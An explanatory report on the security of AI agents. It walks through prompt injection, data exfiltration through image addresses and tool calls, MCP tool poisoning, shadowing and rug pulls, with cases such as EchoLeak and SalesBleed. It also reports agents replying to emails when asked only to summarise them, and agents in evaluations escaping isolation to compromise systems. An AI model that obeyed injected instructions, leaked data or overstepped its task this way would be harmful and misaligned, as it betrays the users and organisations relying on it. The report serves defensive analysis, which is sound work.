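# Attack surfaces of deployed AI agents and how vulnerability catalogues are built

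## What a deployed agent is and what counts as a vulnerability

An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop so that the model can read data, call tools and act for a person or an organisation. The model only turns text into more text. The surrounding software carries out every other action, such as opening a mailbox or changing a file, when the model's output calls for it. NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), a notice from the US standards agency, similarly describes an agent system as consisting of at least one generative model and "scaffolding software" that equips it with tools. People use such systems to write code, browse the web and handle office work, and some run with little or no human oversight.

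Each of an agent's connections to data or a tool is a possible way in for an outsider, and together these connections make up the agent's attack surface. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents*, define it as the inputs and channels that an adversary can control and might use to violate confidentiality, integrity or availability, which means reading what should stay private, changing what should stay unchanged, or stopping the system from working. They wrote on behalf of Perplexity, which sells agents and so has a stake in how governments see the subject, but the definition is conventional.

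### The agent loop

An AI office assistant might have tools to read an employee's email, search the company's files, and send messages. It works under the employee's account, so it can open whatever she can. She might ask it to go through her new email and tell the legal department the status of the supplier contract.

The software first assembles a prompt, the text that the model will receive. It contains the developer's standing instructions, descriptions of the three tools, any earlier conversation and the new request. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the next step for OpenAI's coding agent. The system translates the prompt into tokens, integers that stand for pieces of text, and the model uses them to produce new tokens. These are either a final answer or a request for a tool call. Here the model produces a request to read the inbox. That request is also text,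 a tool's name with some arguments, and the software has not yet accessed the mailbox.

The software determines whether the call runs. According to *How the agent loop works*, Anthropic's documentation for developers who build on its Claude models, the model picks the tool, and the developer's permission rules approve the call, block it or refer it to a human. If the call is blocked, the model receives a refusal and typically tries another approach or reports that it could not proceed. An approved call runs with an account's credentials, in this case the employee's, so the mail server handles the request like any other from her.

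The software then appends the emails to the prompt and runs the model again on the longer text. The model outputs a tool call to search files, the software appends those results too, and the model then outputs a call to message the legal department. The loop stops when the model's output contains no tool call. Bolin mentions that one turn can involve hundreds of tool calls, and that the software carries the conversation history, including those calls, into the next turn. An email the assistant read at nine o'clock can therefore still be in the prompt at ten, when the employee asks about something else.

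A trust boundary is a line where data or requests pass from a less trusted party to a more trusted one. The office assistant has one at the mail tool, since anybody who knows the employee's address can write text that enters the prompt. The boundary at the file search is easier to overlook, because a shared drive holds documents from clients, suppliers and people who left years ago. A third boundary lies between the model and its tools, where generated text becomes an action taken with the employee's authority. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers at Google, Nvidia, several universities and two security organizations, calls this the action boundary. The send tool also needs watching because it can send company data to people with no right to it.

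### Why a model does not keep instructions and data apart

The model receives the employee's request and a stranger's email in a single sequence of tokens. Databases once had a similar problem. If a web form asks for a surname and the application pastes the answer into a command in the database language SQL, a visitor can type a fragment of SQL instead of a name and get the database to run it. Parameterised queries, or prepared statements, prevent this wherever developers use them. The application supplies the command with an empty slot for the surname, and the database treats whatever fills the slot only as a value, so a malicious surname matches no customer.

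A language model has no such slot. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, an article from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C explains that the model makes no inherent distinction between data and instructions: "there is only ever 'next token'". Developers do label the parts of a prompt. In OpenAI's interface each item has a role, and Bolin lists the roles from highest to lowest priority as system, developer, user and assistant. But the labels are just more input, and the model learns in training how much weight to give them. That training works most of the time, whereas the database is built never to treat the contents of its slot as instructions. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a review of the field, concludes that training models to rank instructions this way reduces the risk without eliminating it.

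Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. It is indirect when it arrives in content the agent reads, such as an email. When the agent then carries out the attacker's task, the attack is called agent hijacking.

Training has narrowed the gap considerably. In *RAISED*, Dhouib, Elliker and colleagues (2026) trained an open model from Google's Gemma family to behave the same way whether or not a tool's output contained an injection. This reduced the share of attacks that succeeded on AgentDojo, a widely used set of simulated agent tasks, from 39.5% to 1.0%. Anthropic reported even better figures for Claude Opus 5 in July 2026. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, no attack succeeded in 129 browser scenarios, and in a more general test by the security firm Gray Swan, the success rate after 15 attempts was 2.0%.

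How reassuring these numbers are depends on the attacker. Dhouib and colleagues used static attacks, in which the injected text is not tailored to the model under test. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, compared static and tailored attacks on an email assistant. Static attacks succeeded less than 1% of the time, but the rate was 96.7% when an automated procedure adapted the story around the request to make the action look appropriate to the assistant. A low success rate for static attacks is therefore weak evidence of how an agent would fare against an attacker who can revise and try again. The Gray Swan test is better evidence, though fifteen attempts are few for an attacker who can send email for free. Poireault (2026), in *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*, reported that a researcher from OWASP, the Open Worldwide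 Application Security Project, was still calling prompt injection an "unresolved problem" in June 2026.

Training a model to ignore every instruction that comes from a tool would interfere with legitimate work, which is full of such instructions. Dhouib and colleagues describe a password change in which a tool returns a verification code. The original model enters the code and completes the task, but a model with earlier defensive training stops to ask the user for the code, even though the user had told it to complete the job alone. *On Task, Off Track* (2026), which tests models against injections that stay close to the user's real task, gives a more workable rule that outside content may inform the task but cannot authorise a departure from what the user and the developer asked for. If an email says that the contract has moved to another folder, the office assistant may look there, but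 it may not treat an email as permission to send the contract to whoever wrote it.

That still leaves emails that make a claim but give no order. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's example is a request for a travel refund which states that the department head has approved it. The agent should go ahead if the statement is true, but the same email is an attack if it is false. They use cases like this to argue, informally, that no fixed policy can stop every such attack without also blocking some honest requests. Their argument depends on the agent being unable to check the claim. It doesn't apply where software can look up the approval in a record that outsiders cannot change, but a lot of office work has no such record.

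In security, a confused deputy is a privileged program that a less privileged party tricks into acting for it. David C calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies and concludes that designers should expect the confusion and limit its effects with ordinary code, rather than hope for a fix inside the model. The article passes on a simple rule that a model's privileges should drop to those of any party whose text it processes. Under this rule, an office assistant could read a stranger's email but could not then search the company's files, which would make it much safer but less useful.

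### Weakness, vulnerability, technique, attack, incident

Suppose the office assistant has sent the supplier contract to a stranger because it followed instructions in the stranger's email. Security specialists have a different term for each part of this incident.

| Term | Meaning | In the office assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Weakness | A type of mistake in design, code or configuration that can lead to vulnerabilities | Software lets a model that reads outside mail send messages with no further check |
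| Vulnerability | A particular flaw in a particular product that an attacker could use to break its security | Release 4.1 of the assistant sends files to outside addresses without asking the employee; release 4.2 asks |
| Attack technique | A way in which attackers act, whatever flaw they use | Indirect prompt injection by email |
| Attack | One use of a technique against one target | On 3 March somebody sends such an email to an employee of one firm |
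| Incident | An event in which an organisation's security actually suffers | The contract reaches the stranger |

An attack may not cause an incident, because the model may ignore the email or the software may block the call. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* holds that if the system blocks a prohibited action before execution, no security violation has occurred, whatever the model requested. On that view, the fix for release 4.1 is to add the missing check on outgoing messages, and the model's susceptibility to such emails is a known property of an untrusted component. David C uses "vulnerability" more broadly and treats prompt injection as a class of vulnerability.

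Official definitions of a vulnerability differ. NIST's glossary lists several, ranging from an error in software to "a condition that enables a threat event to occur". It also quotes an older definition from the CVE Program, which runs the main public list of vulnerabilities, that placed the weakness in "computational logic (e.g., code)". The program's current glossary no longer mentions code and requires only that a product contain at least one weakness that somebody can exploit, according to *Vulnerability*, a page from the separate vulnerability database VulDB. The wording matters for AI because a model's behaviour comes from training, so when the model follows instructions in an email that it should have ignored, nobody can point to a faulty line of code.

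Agent products also have ordinary software flaws. Li and colleagues cite CVE-2026-25253, a vulnerability in the open-source assistant OpenClaw that let an attacker run code on the user's machine after a single click. The attack did not depend on the model's behaviour.

Four public catalogues cover this ground, and each has its own unit:

- CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) records disclosed vulnerabilities in particular products. In the CVE Program's *Terminology* each identifier refers to one specific vulnerability.
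- CWE (Common Weakness Enumeration) lists types of weakness, which MITRE's *About CWE* describes as conditions that "could contribute to the introduction of vulnerabilities". MITRE is the American non-profit that maintains the list.
- MITRE ATLAS lists attack techniques against AI systems, together with case studies.
- The OWASP lists rank the risks that a community of practitioners considers most serious, and an entry may be a weakness, a technique or a consequence.

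For example, SQL injection is a type of mistake with the number CWE-89, as OpenSSF's *Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE)* notes, while a publicly known case of it in one company's product would get a CVE identifier.

### Attackers and agents that go wrong unprompted

The assistant could also send the contract to a stranger without an attacker's involvement, by confusing two people called Martin. NIST's notice lists hostile data, models with deliberate backdoors, and uncompromised models as separate sources of risk. An uncompromised model may still do damage, for instance by pursuing an objective that nobody intended. Li and colleagues add more ordinary causes, such as a recovery routine that repeats a completed action, or a wrong fact in the agent's memory that affects later decisions. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* mentions agents in internal evaluations, running with reduced safeguards,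 that got around their isolation and compromised systems at OpenAI and at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

It can be hard to tell from the outside whether an attack caused an agent's mistake or the agent overstepped its instructions unaided. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian built 4,200 pairs of work emails, with the two emails in each pair differing in a single clause. One claimed an authority that the user had never given, and the other made a neutral request. The user had asked only for a summary, so the model should not have replied to either. Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, replied in 54.0% of cases with the false claim and 49.8% without it. Most of what might look like a successful attack in this test was the model overstepping its instructions unaided. A version with extra training against prompt injection did worse, replying in 88.2% and 85.1% of cases, respectively.

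A check on outgoing messages would catch both the mistake about the two Martins and the malicious email, and *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* calls for controls at the action boundary that hold whatever the cause. But the two problems need different analysis. How often an agent oversteps through its own errors, and under what conditions, is a matter of reliability and alignment. An attack surface exists only in relation to somebody who can reach it, so analysing one starts with identifying who can write to each channel. Li and colleagues name the providers of outside content, the suppliers of models and tools, attackers on the network, insiders, and people with access to the user's device. For the office assistant, the largest group by far is everyone who can send the employee an email.

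## Exposure through the content an agent reads

Besides email, agents read web pages, shared files, customer records and much else, and different people can write to each of these channels.

| Channel | Who can write to it | What brings the text to the model |
|---|---|---|
| Web pages | Anyone with a website and, on many other sites, anyone who can post a comment or review | The agent opens the page because the user named it or a search returned it |
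| Email | Anyone who knows or guesses the address | The user asks something that makes the agent search the mailbox |
| Shared documents | Colleagues, plus clients and suppliers whose files somebody has saved | A search of the company's files returns the document |
| Customer forms | Any visitor to the company's website | An employee or an automatic process has the agent handle the new record |
| Code repositories | In a public project, anyone who can report a bug or propose a change | A developer asks a coding agent to work on the project |
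| Images | Anyone who can send or publish one through the channels above | The agent opens the page, email or file that contains the image |
| Audio | Anyone who speaks on a recorded call or leaves a voicemail | The software transcribes the recording or passes the sound to the model |

None of these rows requires the user to do anything unusual. Security researchers call an attack zero-click if the victim does not need to open a hostile message or follow a link. The term can mislead, because somebody usually still has to use the agent. *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* (Faisal, 2026) describes attacks in which the recipient never opened the malicious email, but Copilot pulled it into its prompt when they asked an ordinary work question. *SearchLeak Flaw Exposed Sensitive Data in Microsoft 365 Copilot* (Underhill, 2026) reported a flaw in the same product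 in June that did need one click. Teaching staff to distrust links may help against an attack that needs a click, but not against one that uses an unopened email.

Customer forms are an easily overlooked attack surface. They put visitors' text in the company's own database, alongside employees' records, and an agent that reads it weeks later may have no sign that it came from a stranger. OECD's *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks* (2026), an entry in a public monitor of AI incidents, describes such flaws, which Capsule Security found in Microsoft Copilot Studio and Salesforce Agentforce, two platforms companies use to build agents. Attackers could have used public forms to extract corporate data, and both suppliers issued patches.

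Images and audio mostly give the same outsiders another way to deliver their words. A filter that checks only an email's text will miss a sentence in an attached image unless the software extracts it first. Everyone on a call would normally hear hostile words spoken in a meeting, but an agent may transcribe and file a voicemail that no human ever plays.

### The way in and the way out

An attacker can steal data through an agent if the agent has access to private data, reads the attacker's hostile text, and has a way to send the data out. Willison calls this combination the "lethal trifecta" in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*.

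Data can leak through a displayed picture, which is a less obvious route than a tool that sends email. To display a picture from the web, a chat window sends the picture's full address to the server that hosts it. If the model has written company data into that address, whoever runs the server receives the data as soon as the window tries to load the picture. Zenity, a company that sells security for agents, traces the technique to a demonstration by the researcher Johann Rehberger against a Bing agent in June 2023, and notes that it still worked more than two years later.

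Blocking all text from outsiders would keep hostile text from hijacking the model, but this is rarely practical because reading such text is a large part of what people want an office assistant to do. Blocking the routes by which data could leave the company keeps the data inside, although the model can still be hijacked. Software can enforce this kind of restriction, for example with a list of approved web addresses, without having to recognise hostile text.

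An exit rule protects only against leaks. A hijacked agent can still delete a file, change a record or give its user a false summary. The rule also has to cover every exit, including those the customer cannot see. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) discusses ShadowLeak, an attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research agent when connected to a user's Gmail. Visually hidden instructions in an email made the agent look for sensitive data in the inbox and visit a web address that included the data. The visit came from the service's own servers, so neither the victim's browser nor the employer's monitoring tools could have recorded it. The researchers who found the flaw reported that the attack succeeded every time in repeated controlled tests.

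### EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers questions by searching an organisation's material and putting the results that seem relevant into the model's prompt. In January 2025 Aim Labs, Aim Security's research team, reported to Microsoft that an outsider could abuse this with a single email. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025), Aim Labs' post about the finding, calls the underlying problem an "LLM Scope Violation".

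Copilot failed to separate outside email from the organisation's private data. A stranger's email could enter the same prompt as confidential files, and instructions in it could direct Copilot to material that the sender had no right to see. In the researchers' demonstration, Copilot retrieved data from beyond the malicious email and put it into a web request that the attacker could observe. An article from United Nations University lists emails, OneDrive files, SharePoint documents and Teams conversations as sources that Copilot could draw on, which for many companies contain most of their written information.

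The case study *EchoLeak* (2025) finds that the attack got past several of Microsoft's defences, including a filter for "cross-prompt injection", Microsoft's term for indirect prompt injection. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install, and published an advisory in June 2025. According to The Hacker News' *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction* (2025), the advisory describes the flaw as "AI command injection in M365 Copilot" through which an unauthorised attacker could disclose information over a network. There was no evidence of malicious use.

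Microsoft assigned the flaw the identifier CVE-2025-32711. The record, as reproduced in GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711*, lists Microsoft 365 Copilot as the affected product and has a dash in place of a version number. Microsoft scored the severity at 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5. *Compositional Threat Analysis* notes that both scores describe a flaw an attacker could reach over the network without privileges or any action by the user.

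The fix did not settle the matter. Cato Networks bought Aim in September 2025, and in December 2026 the same team announced three more zero-click attacks on Copilot, which Simonovich (2026), in *ReLeak*, presents as a sequel. All three began with an unread email, but each had its own exit, as Faisal explains:

- An image address carried the data out when Microsoft's Bing service fetched the image (CVE-2026-124115, fixed on November 15).
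- Copilot saved an Office or PDF file containing a link loaded with data, and the data left when Microsoft's background processing accessed the file (CVE-2026-124132, fixed on November 11).
- Code that Copilot ran in a supposedly isolated environment sent the data straight to an outside server (CVE-2026-78501, fixed on September 17).

Cato had reported these between July 29 and August 20, so two of the fixes took roughly three months. Microsoft's injection protections blocked none of the three attacks, and Cato knew of no affected customers. The researchers concluded that "too little progress has been made". Cato sells AI security products and has an interest in saying so, but the range of features the attacks used supports the complaint. Customers want to display images, write files and run code, and each of these features gave attackers another way to extract data.

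### SalesBleed in Salesforce Agentforce

Salesforce sells customer relationship management (CRM) software, which companies use to keep records of their customers and possible sales. Its Agentforce platform lets them build agents that work on these records. Many of these companies also use Web-to-Lead, a standard feature that turns an enquiry on a public website into a new "lead" in the database.

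Agentforce had already leaked data through this form once. In July 2025 the firm Noma Security reported a flaw called ForcedLeak. According to The Hacker News (2025), it affected any organisation that used Agentforce with Web-to-Lead switched on. To stop such leaks, Salesforce began enforcing Trusted URLs, a list of approved web addresses, and re-secured an expired domain that attackers could have exploited, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical Vulnerability in Salesforce AgentForce Exposed*.

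The SalesBleed attack bypassed that list. Zenity Labs published the findings on September 24, 2026, and *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk* (Poireault, 2026) summarises the attack. An attacker with no Salesforce account could submit a lead containing hidden instructions. When an Agentforce agent later processed the record, it followed them and queried other data.

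The agent treated text from a public form as instructions. The check on outgoing addresses also mishandled some domains and character sequences, according to *Один вредоносный лид против всей CRM*, a Russian news report (Antipov, 2026). Data could leave when the employee's browser loaded an image or when the workplace chat service Slack fetched a link preview. Agentforce could tell the employee that security policy had blocked the content even though the request had already gone out. The hostile lead stayed in the database, so each new request about it could trigger the instructions again.

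Zenity's demonstration extracted company names, deal sizes and email addresses. The exposure was wider, because the instructions could have requested anything the agent's query tool could reach. The agent in the test environment had permission to read customer accounts as well as leads, according to a Japanese news report, *Salesforce Agentforceの「SalesBleed」脆弱性* (三村, 2026).

A third flaw let Agentforce reply in Slack conversations without asking the employee and without clearly showing who had initiated the message. An outsider could therefore have used the agent to send phishing messages, which try to trick people into giving up passwords or other secrets, from a source that colleagues trusted. Blocking every outbound address would not have prevented this, because the attack did not depend on data leaving.

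Zenity reported the flaws on June 1. Poireault dates the fix for the address check to August 18, and Antipov dates confirmation of that fix to August 19. Salesforce had corrected the labelling of Slack messages by August 20, and by September 21 Zenity had confirmed fixes for the whole attack, including a default requirement that users approve risky actions in Slack. 三村 reports that SalesBleed has no CVE identifier and that public material shows no malicious use. A search of the CVE list alone will therefore find EchoLeak but not SalesBleed, although both let an outsider use text to extract a company's private data.

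### How often attackers use it

EchoLeak, ReLeak and SalesBleed are all researchers' demonstrations with no publicly known victims, but real attacks of this kind could go unnoticed. An employee who gets a normal-looking answer has no reason to report anything, and in a case like ShadowLeak the employer's own logs may not help. *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported in August that criminals were developing tools to target AI agents. This is evidence of intent, but it doesn't show how many hostile messages are in circulation or how many have worked.

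Estimates of how common injected instructions are depend heavily on what is counted. A scan of public web pages for text addressed to AI systems would pick up jokes, researchers' tests, articles that quote an attack as an example, and shops asking assistants to recommend their products. Only some of these are attacks. Of the attacks, only some will be on pages that agents visit, and fewer still will get a model to act. A web scan also cannot cover mailboxes or customer databases, where the hostile text in EchoLeak and SalesBleed would have been. An email provider could count suspicious messages in mailboxes, but only those its own detector recognised.

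### Filters, training and separation

A filter examines incoming text and blocks or removes whatever looks like an injected instruction before the model reads it. Microsoft's filter failed against EchoLeak, and the company's injection protections later failed against all three ReLeak attacks. These failures show that a determined attacker can get through, but they can't be used to estimate a failure rate, because researchers publish the attacks that worked and not the crude ones that a filter stopped.

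Because attacks are rare, a filter can also flag far more harmless emails than malicious ones. Suppose a company receives 100,000 emails a day, ten of which contain an injection, and its filter catches 90% of attacks and wrongly flags one harmless email in a thousand. The filter will stop nine of the ten attacks but also flag about 100 harmless emails, or about eleven for every attack it catches. The company can make the filter less sensitive and miss more attacks, or pay someone to review the flagged emails. An email that contains a false claim but no instructions may also have nothing in it for the filter to detect.

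In the test by Dhouib and colleagues, model training cut the success rate of untailored attacks to 1%, but repeated attempts can still make at least one success likely. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is 63% for *p* = 1% and *n* = 100. Real attempts are not independent, and the same email may fail a hundred times against the same model. An attacker who tailors the message, as Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian did, can succeed on far more than 1% of attempts.

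Separation is meant to keep untrusted text away from the model that controls the tools. *EchoLeak* lists "prompt scope isolation" among its proposed fixes, along with better filtering and restrictions on output. In a strict version, one model reads the stranger's email but has no tools and can return only an answer in a fixed form. A second model controls the tools and never receives the email. For the supplier contract, the first model might be limited to "signed", "unsigned" or "unknown". A hostile email could still make that answer wrong, but it could not add a new task, such as sending the contract to somebody else.

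This protection does not depend on anyone recognising an attack, which is its main advantage over filtering and training. But it makes the agent less flexible, because many requests need more than a fixed answer. If an employee asks for a summary of an email, the first model has to return free text, and hostile instructions can survive in a summary. Developers can send the summary directly to the employee and keep it out of the second model's prompt, but then the agent cannot act on it. A request such as "do whatever the client asks for in this email" is even harder to handle safely, because the outsider's text is supposed to determine what the agent does.

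Suppliers add a human check before certain actions where hostile text may still get through. In August 2025 Salesforce announced changes to the confirmation setting for agent actions including creating cases and cancelling orders, citing prompt injection as the reason on its *Security Advisories* page. Such a check works only if the software waits for the answer. Antipov mentions a flaw found in September 2026 in the coding tool Kiro, where a user's working data could reach an attacker's server before the user gave permission.

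## Exposure through tools, connectors and third-party components

The software that carries out a model's requests can have flaws, and the agent's owner often did not write it. It may come from a supplier, an open-source project or a public registry. An attacker who can tamper with it there may be able to compromise the agent without sending it malicious input, such as an email.

### What happens in a tool call

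Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting agents to outside tools and data through small programs called servers. It launched in November 2024, and by July 2026 developers were downloading its software kits more than 400 million times a month, according to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026). Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), a chapter of the specification, sets out the steps of a call. If the office assistant searches the company's files through an MCP server, they are as follows:

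1. The assistant's software, called the client, asks the server for its list of tools. The server returns each tool's name, a description in ordinary language, and a schema, which is a formal list of the arguments that the tool accepts. The client puts all this in the model's prompt, usually without checking that the description is accurate or free of instructions.
2. The model writes a request with arguments, such as a search term and a folder name. The schema can require the folder name to be text, but it cannot establish that the employee wanted that folder opened.
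3. The client passes the request to the server, which runs it, often under an account that can reach far more than one search needs. If the server assumes that the client has already checked the arguments, perhaps nobody has.
4. The server returns its output, and the client adds it to the prompt. The output may include a stranger's text, and whoever controls the server can make it return anything.

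The MCP specification requires servers to validate all inputs, control access, rate-limit calls and sanitise outputs. It only recommends that clients ask the user to confirm sensitive operations and show the arguments before sending them. Compliance is up to the developers in both cases. The March 2025 version, in a copy hosted by Glama (2025), states that MCP "cannot enforce these security principles at the protocol level".

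### Old software flaws in new tools

A model generates a tool's arguments from everything in its prompt, including strangers' emails, so an outsider may be able to influence any of them. Developers should therefore treat these arguments like text typed into a public web form, even when they come from the company's own model. Four well-known types of flaw can arise when developers don't do this, and CWE had entries for all four long before language models could call tools.

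Command injection occurs when a program pastes outside text into an operating-system command and the system runs part of that text as a separate command. For example, a tool that converts documents might paste a file name into a command, and a malicious name could start a second program. Clients can have the same flaw. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* warns that a malicious server can supply a specially written sign-in address to a client that opens addresses through the command line. The remedy is to pass the outside text separately from the command, as in a parameterised database query.

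Path traversal lets a request escape the folder that a tool is supposed to stay in. The office assistant's file tool might be meant to read only the contracts folder, yet accept a path that leads up one level and down into payroll. Links between files can have the same effect. The Amazon Web Services bulletin *CVE-2026-12957 and CVE-2026-12958* (June 2026) disclosed that a missing check on links in the company's coding tools had let file paths lead out of the workspace. Software can prevent this by working out where a path ends up before deciding whether to open it.

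In server-side request forgery, an outsider gets a server to fetch an address that the outsider cannot reach directly. For example, a tool that summarises web pages might accept the address of an internal administration page and return its contents. According to the researcher Syed Anas Mohiuddin, cited in *Google, JPMorgan and two governments fixed the same MCP flaw* (Stanciuc, 2026), Google, JPMorgan, the database company Weaviate, the French state's digital agency and an Indonesian city had all fixed this flaw in their MCP servers. The official guidance recommends blocking private addresses and checking again after every redirect, since a harmless-looking address can forward the request to an internal one.

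Unsafe deserialisation affects programs that save objects to a file and later rebuild them. Some formats, including Python's standard pickle format, can carry code that runs during rebuilding. If an agent saves a half-finished task in such a format and an attacker can alter the file, resuming the task will run the attacker's code. A format that holds only data, such as JSON, avoids the problem.

Asking the user for approval helps only if the software asks before the calls that could do harm. AWS's *Amazon Q Developer and Kiro* (2025) reports that file-search commands such as "find" and "grep" could run without human confirmation when the agent accessed a malicious file. Exempting commands by name is risky because some ordinary commands have options that do much more than the name suggests. *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* (2026) identifies three forms of human oversight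 that developers use: approval prompts that block a call until the user responds, lists of allowed actions, and logs, which can help an investigator afterwards but do not stop the call.

Sometimes an attacker can bypass the model entirely. *MCP as the New Attack Surface* (Trent, 2026) describes two critical flaws in Langflow, an open-source program for building agents, that IBM disclosed in October. One gave administrator access to anybody who requested it, because automatic login was on by default (CVE-2026-93680). The other allowed code injection (CVE-2026-110186). Attackers needed no account to exploit either flaw, and both scored 9.8 out of 10 for severity. Earlier fixes for the login flaw had shortened how long the access lasted but still let anybody obtain it.

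### Who runs the servers

Anyone can write and publish an MCP server. Some servers are programs the user downloads and runs, while others run on remote machines controlled by a software company, a hobbyist or somebody unknown.

A local Model Context Protocol (MCP) server usually has the same privileges as the client that started it. MCP's *Security Policy* explains that a malicious server can run any code it contains because the user launched it, and that the standard local connection "is not a sandbox". The maintainers therefore do not count such code execution as a vulnerability in the protocol. They require clients that offer one-click installation to show the exact command and get the user's approval. This protects users who can read the command, but it reveals little about the code that the command will download.

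The operator of a remote server receives every argument the model sends and can change how the server behaves at any time without the user installing anything. Connecting to a remote server does not by itself let it run code on the user's machine.

Both local and remote servers can influence the model before anyone uses their tools. *Jumping the line* (2025), by the security consultancy Trail of Bits, explains that tool descriptions enter the model's context as soon as the client loads them. If a description contains hidden instructions, the model has already read them by the time the user sees a request for approval. The user might then approve a call to a different, trusted tool with arguments that the hostile description has shaped, a problem Trail of Bits calls "human-as-the-rubber-stamp".

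### Invariant Labs' findings

On April 1, 2025, the firm Invariant Labs published *MCP Security Notification*, which gave the name "tool poisoning" to instructions hidden in a tool's description. In one test on Cursor, a popular coding agent, a poisoned description on a server Invariant had built led the agent to read access keys and private configuration files on the user's machine and send them to the server in an argument to the tool. Cursor asked for confirmation, but its dialog did not show the full argument, so the user could not see the keys.

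In another test, the researchers connected a malicious server alongside a trusted one that sent email. The malicious server's description changed how the agent used the trusted email tool, so that it sent messages to the attacker even when the user had named another recipient. The agent never had to call the malicious tool. Invariant calls this "shadowing". Reviewing servers one at a time can miss it because the attack depends on two of them.

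Invariant also warned of a "rug pull", in which a server presents a harmless description for approval and replaces it later.

Invariant sells security tools for agents, and it tested only one client, Cursor, using servers designed to make the attacks succeed. The tests don't measure how often such attacks happen, and models have since had more training against injected instructions. But the mechanism is not limited to Cursor, because a model needs a description of a tool to use it. *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* (2026) found that most clients accept servers' descriptions without rigorous validation.

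### When a description changes after approval

Suppose the employee approves a calendar server in January, and its operator rewrites a tool description in March. The specification allows tool lists to change, which is reasonable because suppliers add features and correct mistakes. Under the specification, servers that support change notices should send them to subscribed clients. The client can then fetch the new list and put it in the prompt, and no rule requires it to ask the employee again. Schneider's *Why MCP security is different* cites a 2025 finding by Elastic Security Labs that most clients don't ask for approval again after such a change.

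Invariant recommended pinning, in which the client stores a hash, or short fingerprint, of the approved tool description. If the description changes, the hash no longer matches, and the client can suspend the tool until somebody reviews it. Pinning would catch a rewritten description, but it would miss a change to the code behind it, which the operator of a remote server can make without editing the description.

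Frequent updates also make it harder to review every change. *Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) examined the full public MCP registry in August 2026. Of the servers with more than one version on record, 51.1% had changed what they advertised between versions, and 40.6% had done so silently. More worryingly, 4.2% had redirected their remote address to a different host while keeping the same registry identity, and the protocol does not notify installed clients of such a move. Most of these changes are probably routine maintenance, so if clients asked for approval after each one, users might soon approve them without reading.

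The maintainers have made several changes since Invariant's post, mostly to other parts of the protocol. The March 2025 revision, released six days before that post, had already introduced annotations, which are labels a server can use to declare that a tool only reads data or may destroy it. Clients must treat these labels as untrusted unless they trust the server. In a post about annotations a year later, Model Context Protocol (2026) wrote that "An untrusted server can lie" and that firm guarantees require network controls or sandboxing. It added that risk depends on the whole session, since users routinely combine tools from several servers. Five proposals for new or related labels were open when the 2026 post was published.

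The November 2025 revision of the Model Context Protocol updated its security guidance (Model Context Protocol, 2025). The larger July 2026 revision made three changes to tool lists (Model Context Protocol, 2026). A server may no longer vary its list between connections, each list carries a time after which the client should refresh it, and clients choose whether to receive notices of changes. These rules make honest servers more predictable, but a malicious operator can ignore them.

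The July revision also tightened the rules for signing in. Dhamsania warns in *MCP has tightened its authentication rules four times* (2026) that older servers may not have kept up. The same revision removed sessions from the protocol, so servers that need to keep information between calls must now manage it themselves. Akamai, which sells network security, believes this moves more of the security work to developers, according to SC Media's *Model Context Protocol overhaul introduces new security challenges for developers* (2026).

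The Model Context Protocol project has not settled how to treat changes to a tool's description after approval. The agenda of its Security Interest Group includes whether to treat them as ordinary new versions, as grounds for fresh approval, or as security events. The official security guidance has no section on poisoned or altered descriptions. Until a rule exists, each client's developer decides whether to pin descriptions to the approved version. The project plans its next specification for March 30, 2027, according to its blog.

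### How common flaws are in MCP servers

Several research groups have tried to measure how many servers have flaws. In the first large study, summarised in *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling*, Hasan and colleagues analysed the code of 1,899 open-source servers. Li and Gao (2025), in *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol*, covered six public registries and built a scanner for misleading descriptions and exploitable code. Kraishan's registry census included a scan of any available source code. *Exposed by Design* (2026) instead tested servers running on the public internet.

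| Study | Sample | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hasan and colleagues | 1,899 open-source servers | Automated code analysis | 7.2% had general vulnerabilities and 5.5% showed tool poisoning |
| Li and Gao | 67,057 servers in six registries | Study of registries, plus a scanner for descriptions and code | 833 vulnerable servers and 18 with suspicious descriptions |
| Kraishan | 14,353 servers with source code, out of 21,643 registered | Pattern matching, with accuracy measured on 414 hand-labelled findings | About 7.6% had a high-severity flaw, after correction |
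| *Exposed by Design* | 414 running servers | Live tests in July 2026 | 68 reportable vulnerabilities |

A scanner that looks for patterns in code will flag some harmless code. Kraishan checked a sample of findings by hand to estimate the rate of false alarms, and correcting for them lowered the estimated share of servers with a high-severity flaw from 11.14% to about 7.6%. The correction does not account for flaws the scanner missed, so the true share could be higher than 7.6%.

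The estimates for tool poisoning are much further apart. Hasan and colleagues' 5.5% amounts to about 104 servers, whereas Li and Gao found only 18 with suspicious descriptions in a far larger collection. The two groups used different detectors, and a clumsy instruction to the model can look much like a malicious one, so neither number is a reliable measure of the rate of actual attacks.

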